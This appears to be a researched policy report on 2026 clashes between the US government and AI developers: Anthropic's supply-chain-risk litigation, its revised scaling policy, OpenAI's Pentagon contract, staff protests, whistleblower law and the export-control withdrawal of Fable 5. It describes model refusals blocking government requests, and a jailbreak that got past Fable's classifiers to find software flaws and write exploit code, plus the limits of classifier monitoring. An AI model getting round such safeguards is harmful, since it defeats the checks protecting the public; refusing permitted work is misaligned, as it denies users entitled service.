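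On September 25, the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined it. The 2018 law is broader than section 3252. It covers the risk that "any person", adversary or not, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its use. The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed such a risk:

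- Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that prevent it from doing certain tasks.
- Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked on more than one occasion.
- A dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a current overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as it needed.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It found that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards satisfied due process. The 2018 law lets an agency delay notice for urgent national security reasons.

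Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority on similar grounds, arguing that it relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words describe different threats.

### Why the rulings differ, and where the cases stand

Much of the difference comes from what each court was reviewing. The San Francisco court examined the whole campaign, including the president's post and the attempted boycott, under a statute about adversaries, while the D.C. Circuit examined one procurement decision under a statute that covers any person. The courts also considered different dangers. The San Francisco judge found no evidence that Anthropic was likely to sabotage its own product in secret. The D.C. Circuit majority was concerned with whether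 Claude might decline a soldier's request, which was plainly possible.

The courts disagree, though, about the government's motive during the same few days in February. One saw punishment for public criticism, and the other saw a buyer dropping a supplier over a contract term. Both motives were probably present. The contract term explains the decision to stop buying Claude, and anger at the criticism explains most of what the government did beyond that.

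On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

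In San Francisco, the government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was also expected to appeal against the August decision. According to the latest reports, Anthropic goes into December with a judgment against the government-wide ban and the boycott, but the Pentagon may still keep Claude out of its own supply chain, which limits the judgment's value. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

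### Trained-in restrictions as evidence of risk

The D.C. Circuit's first reason could matter to every frontier developer. The court described restrictions that include stopping Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also described the "constitution", a set of principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow.

Trained-in refusals come close to the self-binding that Schelling described. Anthropic can't waive one just by agreeing to, because it would have to train and deliver a different model. Outsiders can also roughly check such a refusal by sending requests to the public version. A contractual limit on a classified network is much harder to check, since even Anthropic can't see whether the Pentagon respects it. The majority therefore faulted the company for using a safeguard that outsiders have better reason to believe in.

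All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reasoning, officials could probably find some support for excluding any of them, so a company's position would depend on whether officials wanted to exclude it. A developer that wants government work now has a reason to sell agencies a version with fewer built-in restrictions, or to keep its limits in contracts, where it can concede them later.

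The ruling may also discourage AI companies from describing their safeguards fully, because fuller descriptions give officials more to quote. The majority took its description of Claude's training from Anthropic executives, including Amodei's account of how the constitution gives the model "identity, character, values, and personality".

Staff have a similar reason to be cautious. One executive asked a supplier about a military operation, and the question became part of the case that Anthropic was a national security risk, even though nobody showed that the executive had tried to stop anything. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies warned the San Francisco court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology.

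The court's majority decided only that the Pentagon had enough support for its conclusion, not that every safeguard is a security risk. It relied on the restrictions together with actual refusals and an ongoing dispute. The statute governs what agencies buy, so it doesn't let officials make Anthropic retrain the Claude that the public uses. A military buyer is also entitled to know what a product will refuse to do. The developer could list the restrictions in advance and let the buyer test for them, which the Pentagon already does with each new version of Claude.

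### The pause commitment

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Earlier versions amounted to a promise to pause, because they committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The company still promises to delay models in some circumstances, mainly those involving a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

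| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk |
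| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close, and at least one lacks strong safety measures | No specific promise to delay |

The policy covers the situations in the first three rows but not the one in the last, which is the kind of race that Anthropic says is likely enough to prepare for. The company also decides for itself which situation it is in, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

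Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a promise of more reporting. It will publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grade its own progress. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report that explains the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. An outside body will check about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the risks Anthropic is taking, but they have less of a fixed standard to hold it to.

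Government secrecy could still limit what outsiders learn. Anthropic may redact a Risk Report to comply with national security restrictions or contracts with third parties. It must get an outside review of the report only when the report covers a highly capable model and the redactions are significant. Even then, Anthropic may withhold anything from the reviewers that it cannot legally share, and the reviewers are not allowed to publish national security matters. The policy asks them to say whether they agree with the redactions in general, so a reader might at least learn that something important was missing.

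### Whether the Pentagon caused the change

Anthropic says it withdrew the commitment because of competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This is a real problem, but it is also a convenient argument for a company that wants to keep releasing models. The danger was foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic also says the situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the commitment before competition had forced the choice.

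The case for blaming the Pentagon rests mostly on timing. The meeting was on February 24, but the pressure had begun months earlier, when Anthropic may have been drafting the new policy. Hegseth had mocked "utopian idealism" about responsible AI in his January order, and Anthropic might have wanted to look less rigid during difficult talks.

Several facts suggest that Pentagon pressure did not cause the change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The Pentagon wanted to change how it could use Claude, and the court's detailed account of the talks mentions no demand about pausing development. Limits on use are set in Anthropic's Usage Policy, which the Responsible Scaling Policy treats as a separate matter. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the scaling policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, so Anthropic can hardly have written version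 3.0 in response to that day's meeting. Two days later, Anthropic refused what the Pentagon had actually asked for, which would be strange if it had just made a concession that officials hadn't requested.

Anthropic had also begun loosening the policy before the dispute. In October 2024, under a different president, it extended the time between comprehensive assessments of its models from three months to six. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pause commitments too. None of those three had received Hegseth's ultimatum. Competition affects all four companies, so it explains the pattern better than a threat to one of them.

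The Pentagon's threats therefore probably did not cause the change, although board papers or early drafts could show otherwise. The government may have contributed more by not requiring third-party oversight of all the relevant developers. Anthropic writes that such oversight, perhaps through national regulation, is probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations, but no federal law required it in February 2026. A rule that also bound its competitors would have removed the company's main reason for withdrawing the promise.

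### A promise kept and a promise withdrawn

Anthropic kept its two limits even though it faced the loss of billions of dollars and Hegseth had pointed out that other suppliers raised no such objections. A company that had adopted the limits only for show would probably have given way, so Anthropic's refusal gave outsiders evidence of its commitment that its published policies could not.

The refusal is weaker evidence of Anthropic's commitment than the threatened losses suggest, because the San Francisco court suspended most of the penalties within a month. Anthropic may also have expected some customers and employees to admire its stand. Michael thought a deal was close on March 4, and nobody outside the talks knows what wording Anthropic might have accepted. The episode is also weak evidence about Anthropic's other promises, since it had already agreed to drop most of its restrictions on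 military use.

Anthropic kept its promise not to permit two uses of Claude, but it could not promise that those uses would never happen, because it cannot see what the Pentagon does with the model. Outsiders can confirm the refusal from court records, but they cannot check how the military used Claude.

The withdrawn promise is weaker evidence of how Anthropic behaves under strain, because the company never had to choose between pausing and falling behind. It does show that the promise was easy to undo, since Anthropic had not given any outside body the power to enforce it and its board could approve the change. But Anthropic announced the change and gave a reason, so outsiders could stop relying on the promise before it mattered. If the company had kept the old text and quietly ignored it, they would have gone on believing it.

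Outsiders would also have noticed a breach of the limits on military use more easily than a breach of the old pause commitment. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", the Pentagon would have had a signed contract and a strong reason to announce it. The evidence that Anthropic had broken the pause commitment would have been an internal judgment that its safeguards were good enough, which few people outside the company could have challenged.

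## OpenAI's Pentagon contract and the staff who objected

On February 27, 2026, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified military networks. It announced the two limits that Anthropic had refused to drop, plus a third, and said it could check whether the military respected them. Anthropic had never been able to see how the Pentagon used Claude, so if OpenAI could check, it had won a stronger promise from the same customer.

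### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the previous evening that the company shared Anthropic's "red lines". According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, his memo proposed a contract allowing any use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. A government can accept those exceptions much more easily than Anthropic's, because they cover uses that are already illegal or technically impractical, while Anthropic wanted to forbid some uses that the law allows.

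OpenAI published extracts from the contract on February 28 in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The three limits rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. The company would run its own "safety stack", the software that monitors requests and can block them. OpenAI engineers would help the government use the system, with safety researchers "in the loop", and both groups would hold security clearances.

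### Which limits go beyond existing law

The contract lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", so a further limit matters only if it forbids something that the law and the Pentagon's own policies allow.

| Subject | The limit, in short | Does it go beyond existing law and policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No |
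| High-stakes decisions | The model will not make decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | No |
| Private information | Intelligence work will comply with the Fourth Amendment, surveillance statutes and Pentagon directives | No |
| Monitoring Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Probably not |
| Domestic policing | None, except as the law permits | No |
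| Domestic surveillance (added March 2) | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data | Possibly |
| Military intelligence agencies (added March 2) | No use without a new agreement | Yes, but OpenAI has published only a description |
| Cloud-only use and company-run safety software | As described above | Yes, but OpenAI has published only a description |

The clauses OpenAI quoted mostly restate rules that already bound the Pentagon. OpenAI described the limits that would add most, but did not quote them. On autonomous weapons, for example, the announcement's "no" is unqualified, but the quoted clause applies only where another rule requires human control. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law bans lethal autonomous weapons in warfare. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the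 Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

OpenAI relies more on the cloud-only rule, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself. Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, reports an unnamed source's objection that much of the identifying and tracking of targets happens in the cloud. If so, the rule could keep OpenAI's model off a drone but still let the model help choose what the drone attacks.

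OpenAI also says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so that the government cannot loosen the limits by changing its rules. The published text gives this only weak support. It cites only one Pentagon policy by date, the autonomous weapons directive of January 2023, and does so in a sentence about testing. The sentence that limits autonomous weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date. An unpublished clause may settle whether the rules are frozen, but Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that nobody can assess this without the full agreement. Tillipman adds that the Pentagon interprets the laws the contract cites.

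### The March amendment

After the announcement, people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the usual rate, and Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences on surveillance. Under the first, which begins "consistent with applicable laws", the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers.

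The amendment addressed a real gap, because American agencies can buy location records and similar data without a warrant and the original extracts did not mention purchases. But "intentionally" is a familiar word in surveillance law. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) explains that the government usually describes the Americans in its databases as incidental to a search for foreigners. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were American, the command acquired sensitive records on nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to.

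Laperruque also points out that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching data it already holds. The amendment would probably stop an officer from setting out to track a named American with purchased data, but it is much less clear whether it would stop an analyst from sorting through a large foreign dataset that happens to include data on Americans. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls such terms "weasel words", though it has spent years fighting these programmes in court and so expects the worst reading.

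OpenAI said the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the models under this contract. This restriction goes beyond what the law requires. However, Altman said the agencies could gain access through "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Laperruque asks whether an intelligence agency could get another military unit to run its requests.

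### Who could detect a breach

OpenAI says its cloud arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. The main tool is a classifier, a smaller model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs and flags or blocks anything that looks forbidden. OpenAI can update the classifiers as it learns. If the arrangement works as described, it is a real improvement on Anthropic's position, because software can block a forbidden request, while a contract clause only gives the company grounds to object afterwards.

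But a classifier processes only the text of a request, and the contract's limits mostly depend on law and intention. A request to match phone locations with home addresses may look much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to people in Ohio. The classifier can't determine whether a lawyer approved the search or why the analyst wants the answer. OpenAI could catch crude violations with a classifier, but in many of the difficult cases it would have to rely on what the Pentagon told it.

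OpenAI's announcement also doesn't explain who keeps the logs, which employees may read them, or whom those employees may tell. On a classified network, a researcher can discuss the logs' contents only with people who have the right clearance and a need to know, which may exclude most of OpenAI's management. The answers may be in a contract amendment dated February 27, which The Intercept obtained by suing for government records and reported on in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), but the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. A legible clause allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings". They might notice misuse there, but their task is to help officials use the system, not to inspect how it is used.

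Outsiders have little other information. The lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Warren wrote in July that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about its classified AI contracts except that they allow lawful operational use.

OpenAI would also have strong reasons to keep quiet about any breach it found. Its stated remedy is to terminate the contract, but it would then lose a major customer and perhaps be treated as Anthropic was. Tillipman adds that termination can't undo a use that has already happened, and that contractors in a dispute must usually keep working and claim money later. The Washington Post has reported that officials would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before they had a replacement. Outsiders can therefore learn almost nothing from the absence of reported breaches about whether the military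 has kept to the limits.

### Whether the safety software can withstand pressure

OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, replied that the critics were wrong to treat one contract clause as the only protection. In a post that Glover quotes, she argued that the Pentagon had been content to let OpenAI build its models however it liked and refuse whatever it liked, as long as the company did not govern military operations through usage policies. She wrote that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway".

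Tillipman partly agrees, and thinks the safety software may be the most meaningful protection in the deal. But the contract promises both "all lawful purposes" and company control of the software, and the published extracts don't settle which prevails when the software blocks something lawful. In his January 9 order, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests the Pentagon thinks lawful use should prevail. Altman told employees that the government would not make OpenAI override a model's refusal, according to Developments Today's *A Principled Departure*. He also said he hoped good models would keep officials interested "even if our safety stack annoys them", and that he expected a competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

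Documents released in September showed that the Pentagon had asked for fewer refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing marked the document as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was an early draft. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but it published the document and reported the denials.

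Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the final text. But even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the language and OpenAI rejected it. That is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's statement that the Pentagon "was not asking us to modify how our models behave", unless she meant only the final round of talks. If OpenAI did refuse, that is to its credit. The D.C. Circuit has since accepted a model's refusals as evidence of supply-chain risk, so refusing the same request again could now do the company more harm.

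### The terms other companies accepted

Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" terms before OpenAI signed. Google followed in late April, and on May 1 the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Reflection and Oracle.

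Google's terms appear looser than OpenAI's. Tom's Hardware reports that Google's system "shouldn't" be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Google must also help adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. The details of Google's terms come from a report in The Information that Reuters could not verify, although a Google spokesperson confirmed that an agreement existed. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who publicly dismissed the limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

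OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If the reports about Google are accurate, either the Pentagon did not offer them or Google did not insist on them. Either way, OpenAI's bargaining position is weaker, because officials who dislike its safety software can turn to suppliers that set fewer conditions.

### Staff objections and what they changed

The staff protest began before OpenAI had signed anything. An open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures early on, nearly 400 of them from Google. The organisers, who worked for neither company, verified that every signatory worked for one of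 them. About half the signatories did not make their names public.

By March 10 the letter had nearly 900 signatures, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. They included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and all signed in a personal capacity. At OpenAI, the safety researcher Leo Gao publicly called the contract's extra restrictions "window dressing" (Fortune, 2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware and robotics work, resigned in early March. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

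Coverage of the letter, the brief and the resignation mentions no dismissals or other punishment. That is mildly reassuring about OpenAI, where Gao criticised the contract by name. Google staff had more reason for caution because the company fired more than 50 people in 2024 after a protest over its military ties, according to The Verge Today (2026). The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported in October that DeepMind employees were still afraid that speaking up would damage their careers, so the memory of past firings can discourage objections even when a company punishes no one new.

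The protests changed OpenAI's contract. OpenAI amended it on March 2, three days after the deal, and Tillipman attributes the amendment to public backlash, including the staff letter and a user boycott. It is impossible to say how much the staff contributed, because customers were leaving at the same time. Altman told employees that rushing the deal had been a mistake, but he also said to them, "You do not get to make operational decisions." OpenAI kept the contract, and no report links the protests to a wider change in its policies.

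Google's staff achieved less. In 2018, employee objections had helped persuade Google not to renew a military contract for analysing drone footage. In 2026, more than 600 employees signed a letter against the new Pentagon deal, and Google responded with a memo saying that it "proudly" works with the military. Fortune (2026) explains that Google can now point to competitors that accepted similar terms, and to the risks of refusing them. Anthropic's treatment had made those risks easy to imagine. In February, before the deal, Google did leave a $100 million contest to build drone-swarm technology after an internal ethics review.

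Several of DeepMind's staff resigned in the autumn, including the engineer Sofia Liguori, whose protest Biddle (2026) describes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Some staff have also sought a formal say. On November 12, two British unions asked a government arbitration body to order a ballot at DeepMind, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. The organisers want a right to refuse certain work on ethical grounds, Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. A union agreement with that right would give staff a protection that a letter cannot, because management could not withdraw it alone.

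### What protects an insider who reports a problem

It matters a great deal whether employees can safely report a breach, because little else would reveal one. For example, an OpenAI engineer with a security clearance might see a military unit using the model to search purchased data for the movements of Americans.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from preventing or punishing reports of danger by employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic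 risk". This is roughly the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities.

SB 53 could therefore protect a researcher who reports that OpenAI hid a dangerous test result, but it would offer little protection to the engineer in the example. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but only when they report a suspected violation of law.

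The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would reach further. It would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to Congress, to federal officials or inside the company, and companies could not make them sign these rights away. That last provision matters because, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff once risked losing their vested shares unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice in 2024 after the press exposed it.

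The European Union's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It bars retaliation and, unlike SB 53, protects some disclosures to the public, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the directive doesn't override national secrecy laws. DeepMind's London staff work outside the EU, under British law, which protects many disclosures but not those that are crimes, such as breaches of the Official Secrets Act.

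In the United States, the law most likely to help the engineer is a general whistleblower law for employees of defence contractors. It protects those who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or serious public danger to Congress, an inspector general or their own managers. But it was written for contracts and grants, and it may not cover the Pentagon's AI deals, which Tillipman notes are reportedly "other transactions" that fall outside the main federal contracting rules.

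A security clearance narrows all these protections further. The engineer could lawfully describe classified events only to people cleared to hear about them, and would risk prosecution for describing them to a journalist. The government could also revoke the clearance, which would end the engineer's work on the contract. Federal law forbids officials to do this as punishment for a proper report, but appeals are handled mostly within the executive branch, and courts have been reluctant to review such decisions since a 1988 U.S. Supreme Court ruling.

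The hardest case for the engineer would be a use that the government considers lawful but that OpenAI has promised to prevent. Most of these laws protect reports of lawbreaking or serious danger, and a broken company promise may involve neither. Kalinowski objected to the deal itself and to how quickly OpenAI made it, so she could explain her resignation publicly. An engineer who resigned over what the military did with the model would have to keep the reason secret.

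## The withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the unpublished rules for new releases

Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with the Pentagon over how the military could use models already on sale. In June 2026 the US government also began to influence when new models could go on sale and who could have them first. It used an executive order, an export-control directive and a private request to OpenAI, but never published a standard for companies to meet.

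### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2. Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework for early access and to prepare the classified tests of hacking ability that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models are covered. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days.

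The 30 days run before the developer gives the model to its "trusted partners". The partner stage comes before public sale and has no time limit, so customers could wait much longer than 30 days.

The order also states that nothing in "this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models, but this clause limits only section 3. A later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and another prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. The Commerce Department therefore kept its powers over exports, which it used ten days later.

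### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners for defensive security work, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts how Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models, not just Anthropic's.

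At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic argued instead, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export", so the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

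Lutnick's directive did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could obey it only by withdrawing them completely, which officials had spent the day asking it to do.

The legal basis was doubtful. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes an expert who said the department had never used this power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Other specialists pointed out that customers use these models remotely, and that export regulations do not control remote use. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground".

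Just Security explains that the act also lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. People found out because Anthropic announced the order and reporters obtained the letter. If Lutnick had sent the letter a week before the launch, customers might have noticed only that a product was late.

### Two accounts of the evidence

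A White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. Lutnick's letter instead warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions (reprinted by News Times, 2026). Both reports can be true if Lutnick named a danger that fitted the statute but offered no evidence of it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's verbal evidence concerned one narrow jailbreak.

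Anthropic gave a fuller account on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several software flaws, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned the flaws but not this code. Anthropic then reported giving the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

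Anthropic attributes the result to how it tuned Fable's classifiers. They block many requests that are probably harmless, leaving a margin around the dangerous ones. A narrow jailbreak may unlock something inside that margin, such as routine bug-hunting. A universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities, and thousands of hours of testing before launch had not produced one.

Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but Amazon, OpenAI or the government could easily have disproved a false claim about what other models can do. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

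Still, officials reasonably worried that a trick that gets past the safeguards for a harmless task might, with more work, get past them for a harmful one. Anthropic's comparison doesn't address this worry, because Fable has far more dangerous abilities behind its safeguards than Haiku does. Settling the question requires testing how far the trick can go. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the case for an emergency withdrawal was weak, although the finding would be more credible if CAISI had published it.

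The two sides also disagree about whether officials had approved the launch. One source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government had received several notices and did not object. By June 15, the company was claiming "explicit approval", according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Not objecting is different from explicitly approving, and because no procedure existed, there was no standard form of approval to check.

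Officials were also angry with Anthropic for reasons unrelated to Amazon's report. Weeks earlier they had threatened export controls because Mythos had gone to a foreign company they linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said it had cut off that company promptly and without needing a threat. The NSA was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable's launch, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, denied any connection with the earlier Pentagon dispute and wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. But one source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", which is not something a company can test for.

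### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26 he allowed Mythos 5 to go to Anthropic's foreign employees. He also allowed it to go to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list of recipients "at any time". On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

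In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity, and to help the government develop standards and protocols for releasing its models, including later ones. The law firm Spencer Fane summarises these commitments from Lutnick's letter in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The Commerce Department may reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The firm notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed and that Anthropic has no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

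Anthropic's list is more detailed. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised officials early access to both the model and its safeguards. It also promised to provide staff to work alongside the testers, supply computing power for government research, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. It had already trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses ordinary coding requests more often.

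Some of this makes Anthropic's safety promises stronger. Testers whom the company doesn't control will examine its safeguards before release, and the company could lose its best products if it backs out. But only the government can enforce these promises, and it can also waive or reinterpret them. The public can't compare Anthropic's conduct with terms it hasn't seen.

Anthropic also promised to show officials its threat intelligence reports, which describe how criminals and foreign states try to misuse its models, before publishing them. The published commitment gives officials no right to edit the reports, but a company whose products depend on Lutnick's goodwill would find it hard to ignore a request to leave something out. By September that goodwill had returned, and Lutnick says in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) that the administration now trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked. They're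 back on the right side."

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 24, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House's cyber and science offices made the request, and that the US government had not previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

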